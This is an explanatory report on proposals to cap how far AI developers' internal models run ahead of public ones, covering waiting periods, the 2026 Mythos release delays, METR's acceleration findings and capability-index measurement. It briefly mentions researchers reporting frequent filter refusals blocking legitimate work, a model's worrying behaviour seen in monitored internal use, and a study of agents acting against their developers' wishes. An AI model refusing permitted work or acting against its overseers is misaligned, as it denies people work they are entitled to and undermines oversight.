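# Caps on the gap between a developer's internal and publicly deployed AI capabilities

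## What the internal-public gap is and what a cap would require

A company that trains a large AI model usually uses it internally before selling access to it, so for some weeks or months its own engineers have a better model than its customers do. The internal-public gap is how far a developer's best internally deployed model is ahead of its best publicly deployed one. A cap on the gap is a rule that would keep it below a set limit. The idea concerns the few leading AI companies, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. Most of the proposals date from 2026, and several are blog posts.

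Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems for work other than testing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines the term more broadly, as making a system available exclusively to its developer. That definition would cover a model still being tested, which is too broad for a cap because every model has to go through testing. Public deployment is a release that lets almost any customer use the model. Limited release falls between the two and gives access to a chosen set of outside partners.

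### One model's path to release

The gap opens when a developer starts using a model internally for real work. During training, the developer saves the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) at intervals, and engineers can test each saved version, or checkpoint. However good a checkpoint is, no gap exists yet, because nobody is doing real work with it. In the case of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic then ran a new 24-hour review of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, before letting it carry out tasks on its own more broadly inside the company.

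Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic described the model as a striking leap over Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, so the gap opened that day, when its staff gained access to a model well ahead of what customers could buy. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's report on the model and its tests, says that staff came to use it "quite broadly", often with more permissions and less human interaction than they had allowed earlier models.

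Anthropic next gave the model to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work, under the name Project Glasswing. This limited release did not close the gap. *Beware delaying public deployment* also does not count such a release as public deployment, on the guess that giving access to a few partners misses most of the benefits. When the essay appeared, four months after the first internal use, Anthropic had still not released Mythos to the public.

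The delay before Mythos's public release was unusually long, in a year when both its developer and the US government held models back, but some delay is normal. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies before release, while the companies tested them for safety and refined them. A public deployment closes the gap only until the next model is ready for internal use. AI companies train new models constantly, as the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, points out, so the gap is better understood as the distance between the best internal model and the best public one, both of which keep improving, than as a one-time delay for each model.

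### Why use inside the company matters

The staff's head start with a new model matters mainly because these models can do AI R&D, the research and development that makes AI models more capable. Stix and colleagues, drawing on the International AI Safety Report, list some of this work: writing the software that trains and runs AI, helping to design chips, and producing and sorting training data. A model that does this work well helps to build a successor that does it better, so the company that started ahead pulls further ahead. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, find that developers increasingly deploy their models in this way with little outside oversight.

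The same loop gives a developer a reason to stop releasing its best work, because a tool that speeds up research is worth more to a company if its competitors lack it. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. Twenty people is a small sample, and several participants named pressures to release, including the need for revenue and a culture of boasting. One of them described a middle course in which the company trains a large model, never releases it, and uses it to train cheaper models for sale. The gap would then never close, however often the company launched a product.

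*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that an AI that does the research shapes the goals of the AI that comes after it. By the time a company is deciding whether to release a dangerously capable successor, it may have made the more important decision, which model to trust with the research, months earlier. This explains the interest in a rule that covers how a company uses AI internally, which safety testing before release does not.

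### Two ways to comply

In its basic form, a cap lets a developer's internal capability exceed its public capability by no more than a set amount. Suppose a regulator scores all models on an agreed scale and sets the cap at 5 points. A developer whose public model scores 100 has just trained one that scores 108. If its staff start using the new model, the gap becomes 8 points and the developer is in breach.

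The company can release sooner, and its staff may then use the 108-point model freely once the public has that model or a weaker version that scores at least 103. Or the company can keep the new model out of its own work, and its staff can use the old one or perhaps an earlier checkpoint that scores 105. Both options satisfy the cap, but their effects are quite different.

After a release, the developer's research continues at nearly full speed, slowed slightly by launch work. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists this work as misuse filters, user interfaces, arrangements with cloud partners and legal work. Everyone outside the company now has a stronger model, including security teams, criminals and rival laboratories. Rivals can use the model for their own AI R&D or train their own models on its outputs, which *Beware delaying public deployment*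 describes as plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing.

Holding back slows the developer's research and gives the public nothing. Customers keep the 100-point model, outside researchers learn nothing more about the new one, and its finished weights are still on the company's servers and still worth stealing.

A cap alone lets the developer choose between releasing a new model and limiting its internal use. A company that wants the model mainly as a research tool has good reason to release it, because it can't make full use of the model internally otherwise. A company that fears misuse, or fears its rivals more than it needs the extra speed, may prefer to wait. To ensure a particular result, the rule has to require it. A release rule obliges the developer to give outsiders access to a model it uses internally, while an internal-use rule restricts what the developer may do with a new model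 inside the company. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively recommends against delaying release unless development and internal deployment slow down as well.

### Caps and waiting periods

People often discuss caps together with waiting periods, and the two are easy to confuse. A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which the developer may not use a model for specified internal work. The best-known version is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where Anthropic's chief executive suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The passage, quoted in full in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), bars the use of a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, but sets no condition about which capabilities the public has. During the wait, staff continue their research with the best model the company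 has already deployed, as *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains.

A cap depends on how two models compare, whereas a waiting period depends on how much time has passed for one. The table shows the consequences for a developer that finishes a model on day 0 and wants to use it for AI R&D immediately, assuming that its public model was as capable as its best internal one until that day.

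| Day of public deployment | No rule | 60-day waiting period | 90-day cap on the time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | Staff lead by 30 days | Public leads by 30 days | Staff lead by 30 days |
| Day 60 | Staff lead by 60 days | Both start together | Staff lead by 60 days |
| Day 150 | Staff lead by 150 days | Staff lead by 90 days | Staff must stop on day 90 and may resume on day 150 |
| Never | Staff lead from day 0 onwards | Staff lead from day 60 onwards | Staff must stop on day 90 |

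A waiting period can shrink, close or even reverse the gap, depending on when the developer releases its models. But a developer that never releases anything complies with the waiting period even as its lead over the public grows without limit. A cap, by contrast, would limit that lead but would not necessarily slow research, since a developer can satisfy any cap by releasing each model on the day it finishes training.

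Patel's proposal combines the two. He would keep the waiting period but require the model to be in public use throughout, so the public would have each model for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor. This would reverse the gap for AI R&D. *Beware delaying public deployment* also favours public release before internal research use, though only in a footnote and only for models that can fully automate AI R&D or are close to doing so.

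### What a rule has to settle

The limit can be set as a number of days or as a difference in capability. A 90-day head start meant less when models improved slowly, and Patel warns that the same number of days will allow a larger jump in ability as AI takes over more of the research. A limit on the capability difference avoids that problem but requires a scale that everybody accepts.

A cap would also have to define which internal uses count. A cap on every use would restrict a good deal of harmless office work. It would also remove a source of evidence about the model. IST notes that Mythos's most worrying behaviour appeared only in monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review. If staff may not use a model before release, customers may be the first to encounter such behaviour. *Beware delaying public deployment* acknowledges that this concern has some force, but still favours using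 a new model first in settings with lower stakes than AI R&D.

A rule that covers only AI R&D is narrower, but its boundary is unclear. Amodei observes that companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, and that these jobs lie on the same spectrum as a model building its successor unaided. The rule would have to specify where on that spectrum the prohibited uses begin. A company that trains a large model only to teach smaller ones is hard to classify, because teaching a smaller model is both AI R&D and the ordinary way to make a product.

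The question of who must receive access is just as open. A rule could demand full public deployment, or accept a limited release to safety researchers, officials or network defenders. AI Frontiers suggests using the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tools. This supports tolerating some gap, provided the right outsiders get early access. Drafters would also have to decide what counts as the same model. Patel would allow the public version to refuse to help with frontier machine-learning research, so that foreign rivals could not use it for their own research. That seems sensible, but such a release would hardly narrow the gap if the gap were measured only by skill at AI R&D.

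The hardest choice is how to treat a model that its developer cannot safely release. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies fear they already have such models. Under a strict cap, a developer could comply only by no longer using the model internally. An exemption for unsafe models would let the gap grow just when the models are most powerful. Patel accepts the strict result, arguing that a company that does not trust its safeguards enough to release a model to the public should not trust that model to build the next one.

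Patel's argument is strong where the fault lies in the model or the systems that monitor it, because those faults matter at least as much inside the company. It is weaker where the danger comes from the user. A developer can vet its few thousand employees for an interest in bioweapons but cannot vet the public, so a model might be tolerable to use internally but reckless to release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, which shares most of Patel's outlook, concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the near term.

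### Proposals and law so far

In 2025, Stix and colleagues set out a first framework for governing internal deployment. It included oversight boards, tiers of access and tests before internal use, but no limit on the gap. The proposals that directly address the gap came in 2026. The AI Futures Project argued for keeping it small and for delays before internal use. Amodei proposed his waiting period in November, and Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, published his amendment to it on 2 December.

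No enacted law appears to impose a cap, though some laws partly cover internal models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the main state laws on frontier AI, require large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover decisions about internal use, and a transparency report when they deploy a new model, as the comparison in FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows. The RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027. In Europe, Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's AI Act may apply even to models that a company never releases. These laws impose duties to assess and disclose, which a developer can meet with a gap of any size. A duty that applies only at public deployment also gives the developer another reason to delay deployment.

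US federal policy is less clear. Under a voluntary framework, developers may submit a model for government review for up to 30 days before release, but the administration has not published the text. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) relays a report that the framework would limit employees' access to the model during the review. If so, the review would delay internal use as well as release, and would widen the gap less than delaying release alone.

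*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) reports that Congress has three serious bills before it and has passed none of them. The closest to a cap is the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, under which government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow. Those limits would slow a developer's internal progress but would not require it to keep its public models close to its internal ones.

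## How far internal models have run ahead of public ones

Before 2026, outsiders could only estimate the lag between internal and public models by the time from the end of a model's training to its release. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. Amodei said in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, but he did not say which of the two versions with that name he meant. The wait was two to five months if he meant the June 2024 version, or six to nine months if he meant the October one. These figures may overstate the lag, because staff don't necessarily start real work with a model on the day its training ends.

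The early lags also mattered less. *Model access for third-parties*, a June 2026 post about outside researchers' access to the best models, argues that successive models used to be so close in ability that using the older one for a few more weeks was not a great hindrance, and that Claude Mythos changed this.

### The delays of 2026

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case because Anthropic published the date of its first internal use, 24 February. On 7 April, Anthropic released the model's system card and gave its Project Glasswing partners access to the model. Customers first got access to a model of that class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

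Anthropic trained a new model, distinct from Mythos Preview, and offered it in two configurations, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Anthropic appears never to have put Mythos Preview itself on general sale, so its time lag must be measured to the release of the first public model of similar ability.

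That model had been on sale for three days when the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as Conner recounts in *The Many Open Questions*. Both models returned on 1 July. *Beware delaying public deployment* was written during the withdrawal, which is why it describes Mythos as unreleased after four months. The table breaks down the 127 days between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the return of Fable 5.

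| Period in 2026 | Days | Who outside Anthropic had a Mythos-class model | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February to 7 April | 42 | No announced users | Testing and preparation |
| 7 April to 9 June | 63 | Selected partners | Anthropic's choice |
| 9 June to 12 June | 3 | Customers and selected partners | None |
| 12 June to 1 July | 19 | Neither customers nor partners had the new models | Government action |

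Customers therefore had no model of this class for 124 days, 105 of them before the government intervened. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) gives weeks or months as the ordinary range, and the first six weeks fell within it.

Anthropic chose to hold the model back for the next nine weeks because of its skill at cyberattacks, although the company's safety policy did not require this. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient, and less than three months later it had a version it was willing to sell. Testing had already shown by April what the model could do, so the remaining wait was mostly for safeguards.

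Computing cost probably played a smaller part. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that the new model's price is less than half that of Mythos Preview. It also reports that Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans on 23 June and charge for each use until it had enough capacity. A shortage of computing power therefore limited how much customers could use Fable 5. It is a reasonable guess that the shortage also kept the more expensive Mythos Preview off the market.

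OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Conner, and *Beware delaying public deployment* lists the restriction as in force in late June. The essay doesn't say when OpenAI first used the model internally, so it doesn't show how long the restriction delayed public release. It also says the export controls on Fable may have delayed internal as well as public deployment. If so, the controls widened the gap by less than the 19 days of lost sales would suggest.

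In November Anthropic again chose to hold models back. On the 30th, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause has no set end date. WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) says it will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harmful use.

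On the same day, Amodei announced a separate delay to pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wants time to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work, and that it is moving more than 100 technical employees off work on advancing the frontier. This delay and the release pause have opposite effects on the gap, because the pause keeps finished models from customers while staff may go on using them, whereas the pretraining delay postpones the next internal model.

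### Five sources of unequal access

Even after a model is released, customers may get less from it than the developer's staff do. *Model access for third-parties* lists five sources of unequal access: non-release (which its author expects to be the most severe), deployment lag, safeguards, cost and rate limits, and elicitation techniques. The post is mainly about safety researchers, auditors and similar groups, but all five affect ordinary customers too.

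A cap would directly address both non-release and deployment lag. It limits the developer's lead in either case, so it works without distinguishing the two, which nobody can do while a model remains internal. The post's author expects public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and expects the lag to grow as governments gain more say in releases and models need more vetting. A company's need for revenue pushes it to release sooner and makes complete non-release less likely. When a reader asked how companies could keep growing without selling better models, the author gave perhaps a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last generation sold widely.

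Whether a cap covers gaps created by safeguards depends on what the regulator tests. Anthropic states that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. A regulator comparing underlying models would find no gap between them, while one comparing the products as sold would find a large gap in biology and cybersecurity.

The post's author did not expect safeguards to matter much, partly because companies might apply them to their own staff and partly because identity checks could exempt trusted users. Several researchers disagreed in the comments. One said that cybersecurity filters had become a huge issue for AI control research even with the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, and that Fable's filters blocked a broader range of work. Another, a strategy researcher at Forethought, reported frequent refusals in about five days of use. According to a further comment, Apollo Research had no access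 to Fable without its strict filters on AI R&D, although OpenAI had given the evaluation group METR an unfiltered GPT-5.6 for pre-release testing. These are anecdotes, but they come from the people the post is meant to help, and they suggest that its author gave safeguards too little weight.

A simple cap would not cover price or rate limits, so a developer could comply by putting its best model on public sale at a price few can pay, or with a low limit on use. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and $50 per million output tokens. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than the public does. The figure is loose, but that kind of advantage would remain even if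 developers released every model. According to the access post, safety groups could probably raise the money for access if developers charged them no markup. To deal with price in general, a cap would need terms on price and volume.

Elicitation means getting the most out of a model, for example by training it further on a particular task or building software around it. Developers can do this freely with their own models, but customers often can't. The post's author expects the effect to be small, because a model tuned for a company's internal work should do well on similar work elsewhere. One reply distinguishes using a model from studying it. A safety researcher studying how a model works may need to retrain it or look at its internal activity, which buying its answers doesn't allow. A cap based on benchmark scores would miss this inequality.

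### Whether AI-assisted research is widening the gap

Patel's warning that a fixed time lag will matter more over time depends on AI speeding up the development of its successors. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine its research from the inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

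METR's work lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

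METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single capability score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR offers two explanations for the lower number: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration would not be real. The result also applies only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and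 progress on messier work could be slower.

Part of the evidence for a faster pace comes from unreleased models. In Mowshowitz's view, including the newer internal models rules out the explanation that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, which someone could still argue from public models alone. Including them also raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. If the unreleased models had only continued the public trend, they should not have raised the estimate, so the increase is weak but direct evidence that Anthropic's internal models were pulling further ahead in the autumn.

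METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this a guess and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation. That weakens one of the innocent explanations Todd offered for the Mythos jump in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Anthropic had made a one-time increase in training compute. METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop a further acceleration over the next year, though it accepts that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model without human help.

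Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out details that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and to give its overall conclusions. The published benchmark analysis is therefore only part of the case. For the rest, readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR's staff did not fully agree on how to interpret the evidence.

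Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but disputes the 80%. METR ruled out the compute used to train a finished model, but researchers also need compute for experiments to work out how to train it. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has strong reason to buy more compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

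If AI doubles what the research staff can do, that alone multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the company also doubles its experimental compute to keep pace, progress rises by a further factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37, so the two together double it. By this calculation, AI accounts for 55% of the combined effect. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to R&D compute.

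The numbers depend on the assumption that Anthropic expanded its experimental compute in step with its researchers' productivity. If extra compute was scarce or expensive, it would have contributed less, and AI's share would be higher. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. A large expansion is therefore plausible, but the total also covers training and serving customers. The split also depends partly on how one counts the compute. In Tadepalli's account, the company buys it because AI has made its researchers more productive, so the purchase could itself count as an effect of AI.

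The source of the speed-up matters for a cap. If a better internal model produces most of it, releasing that model passes much of the advantage to outsiders, but the developer keeps whatever part comes from experimental compute, however soon it releases. Tadepalli concludes that his analysis favours regulations restricting R&D compute.

Unlike Anthropic, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Both findings could be true, since one company may be further along than the other, and METR's lower figure of 1.4 is also some evidence that Anthropic is not typical. But DeepMind was reporting on itself, and in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior executives, called AI's help in building its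 successors a major factor in recent gains.

Neither METR nor DeepMind set out to measure the gap between internal and public models. A developer that improves its models twice as fast will double its capability gap unless it also shortens the delay before release. Anthropic's pace of improvement appears to have risen in the same year that its releases became slower and less certain, so its gap has probably grown. There is too little evidence to say whether the gap has grown at other developers.

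### What outsiders cannot know

Most internal models are undisclosed, and the known lags come from models that companies chose to announce. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company revealed that date. If Anthropic had kept the model internal permanently, it might never have disclosed the date. The public record therefore probably leaves out the longest lags, and it is little help in estimating the size of the gap today.

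Published reports can also lag behind what a company knows. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had made its research less than twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but admitted that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible but suggested a smaller speed-up than the private figures supported, and METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had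 already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Even invited evaluators have only partial access. Lorica notes that METR had no unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, despite receiving what METR called "unprecedented access to internal data". Broader comparisons are rare. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four weeks and examined whether AI agents working inside those companies might act against their developers' wishes. It did not measure how far the agents were ahead of public models.

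Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders can't currently see what happens inside AI companies. It proposes that developers publish how much of their AI R&D is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide up their compute. Those figures would help outsiders judge how fast a company is moving, but would not show how much better its best internal model is than the one it sells.

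## Measuring the gap by time or by capability

To compare a developer's best internal model with its best public one, a regulator has to put both on the same scale. Let I(t) be the score, on day t, of the best model the developer uses internally, and P(t) the score of the best model it sells to the public. The capability margin is then

margin = I(t) − P(t)

and the time lag is the L for which

P(t) = I(t − L).

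In words, L is how long ago the developer's internal models were as capable as its public model is now. If internal scores rise at a steady rate g, then I(t − L) = I(t) − g × L, and putting this into the first formula gives

margin = g × L.

A regulator can convert either measure into the other while the pace is steady. If the pace varies, g is the average pace over the lag.

A developer's internal score stays flat for weeks and then jumps when staff get a new model, so it may never have exactly matched today's public score. The lag can instead be counted from the day the internal score first passed today's public score. For example, if staff move from a 100-point model to a 108-point one on 1 March while customers keep the 100-point model, then on 1 April the margin is 8 points and the lag is 31 days. If the company then releases a weaker version that scores 104, the margin falls to 4 points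 but the lag is still 31 days, because the internal score passed 100 and 104 on the same day. A partial release can therefore satisfy a margin cap without shortening the lag that a time cap limits.

### When progress speeds up

Suppose a developer's internal models gain 12 points a year on a capability index. With a three-month lag, its public model is 3 points behind. If AI-assisted research raises the pace to 48 points a year and the lag stays at three months, the public model is 12 points behind. A three-month cap on the lag would allow both gaps. A 3-point cap on the margin would give the faster developer 3/48 of a year, or about 23 days, before it had to release the new model or stop using it internally.

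A milder version of this change has already happened. Epoch AI finds that the best public score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared. The trend for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. The table applies both limits to the real rates and the invented ones.

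| Index points gained per year | Margin after a three-month lag | Longest lag under a 3-point cap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (non-reasoning models) | 1.5 points | 183 days |
| 12 (invented) | 3 points | 91 days |
| 14 (reasoning models) | 3.5 points | 78 days |
| 48 (invented) | 12 points | 23 days |

So as progress speeds up, a time cap allows a larger gap in ability, as Patel warns, while a margin cap allows fewer days. If the purpose of a cap is to limit what a company's staff can do that nobody else can, the margin is the better measure. But a deadline set by the margin doesn't depend on how long a model takes to test. Anthropic needed 42 days to get Mythos Preview from first internal use to its first outside partners, nearly twice the 23 days in the example.

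A regulator could try to combine the two by writing the cap in days and shortening it whenever progress accelerates, but it would have to detect the acceleration first. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested a way to do this on simulated data in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI. With moderate noise, their method took two to three months to detect a doubling of the pace. It also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations without an acceleration. At 48 points a year, capabilities would advance 12 points in three months, so the revised limit would come late.

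A fixed number of days has the opposite effect when it sets a compulsory delay. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies might do AI R&D only with models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. That rule would keep the model doing the research about 10 points behind the newest one if progress ran at 14 points a year, and 36 points behind at 48 points a year. The project considers this an advantage because the rule has its largest effect where progress is fast and the risk is greatest. It also mentions capping the ECI score of models used for AI R&D, but calls that more complicated. Under the nine-month rule, the public would probably have each model before the company could use it for research, so the margin would be negative for that kind of work.

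### What a lag means for the speed of research

*Model access for third-parties* compares insiders and outsiders by uplift, the factor by which access to a model speeds up work, because index points don't show how much more work gets done with a better model. Its figures are for software research and development and come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model.

| Date in the forecast | Milestone reached inside the company | Insiders' uplift | Outsiders' uplift with a three-month lag | Outsiders' uplift with a six-month lag |
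|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | AI fully automates coding | 2.8x | 2x (marked as uncertain) | 1.5x (marked as uncertain) |
| February 2029 | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 84x | 9x | 3.3x |
| May 2029 | Superintelligence | 1,700x | 84x | 9x |

With a three-month lag, outsiders in May are using the model that insiders had in February, which is why 84x appears in both rows. The same lag leaves insiders 1.4 times as fast as outsiders in June 2028, 9 times as fast the following February and 20 times as fast in May. The ratio climbs because the forecast is superexponential, meaning each doubling of uplift takes less time than the one before. Under steady exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant. If uplift doubled every three months, for example, a three-month lag would always leave insiders twice as fast as outsiders.

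In such a world, the lag permitted by a cap on the ratio would shrink very quickly. A rule that let insiders have at most twice the outsiders' uplift would permit a six-month lag in June 2028. Between February and May 2029, uplift doubles about every three weeks on average, so the same rule would permit a lag of about three weeks.

These figures come from a forecasting model, and nobody has observed growth like this. The post's author also expects the table to overstate the gap, because outsiders will work mostly in fields where AI helps less than it does in software. The dates are no more certain, since members of the AI Futures Project have median forecasts for the automation of coding that range from 2027 to 2030. The table is useful mainly for showing why a lag that seems harmless today might not remain so, and that conclusion depends on growth being superexponential.

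### How the index is built

A margin cap needs a scale for measuring capability, and the ECI is the obvious candidate. The AI Futures Project names it as a possible template for the government's own measurements. The ECI draws on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that differ in difficulty, and few models have been tested on all of them, so a simple average of scores would be a poor measure of capability.

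Ho and colleagues deal with this by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, both on the same scale, and a slope α. They then assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve beyond that point. A computer program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. For the paper it did so with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the sets of benchmarks overlap, the method can compare two models that never took the same test.

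The formula doesn't fix the scale, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The original GPT-4 then scores about 126, so a 3-point cap would allow a lead of about an eighth of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

A single number works fairly well because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In Epoch AI's comparison of 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between pairs was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically.

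It is less clear that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI intends it to, so that a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability, including the ECI, has units with a constant meaning. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. On that basis, a model with a 3-point lead can handle tasks about one and a half times as long, which could mean 90 minutes instead of an hour or six weeks instead of four. A margin cap would treat these two leads as equal, even though a legislator might see them differently.

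### The index as a legal yardstick

Two Anthropic releases show how imprecise capability measurements can be. In Epoch AI's September data, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 157.7 and Claude Fable 5, released less than two weeks later, scores 162.5. If Anthropic's staff had a model of Fable's level while customers had only Opus 4.8, the gap was 4.8 points, well above a 3-point cap. But the 90% intervals, 155.6 to 159.8 for Opus 4.8 and 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5, overlap slightly, and a company facing a fine would point to that overlap in its defense. A regulator that relies on the central estimates will sometimes punish a company for measurement error, but if it acts only on unmistakable differences, it will miss small breaches.

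A model's score can also change when the model hasn't, because Epoch AI refits the whole index with each new result. In June, ProPakistani reported that the index listed Fable 5 at 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. By September they were at 162.5 and 161.7. Such revisions would be a serious problem for a fixed ceiling, since an unchanged model could cross it. They affect a cap on the difference between scores less, because here both scores rose and the difference hardly changed.

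The newest models are the hardest to measure because most benchmarks are too easy for them. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that improves from the benchmark's own difficulty to one unit above it raises its score from 50% to 73%, but the same improvement from four units above to five raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.3%. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos Preview, where most of the benchmarks in its own version of the index were below the model's level, which left a wide margin of error. An internal model that is ahead of everything on sale will usually have the same problem, so the measurement that a cap depends on will be the least certain one.

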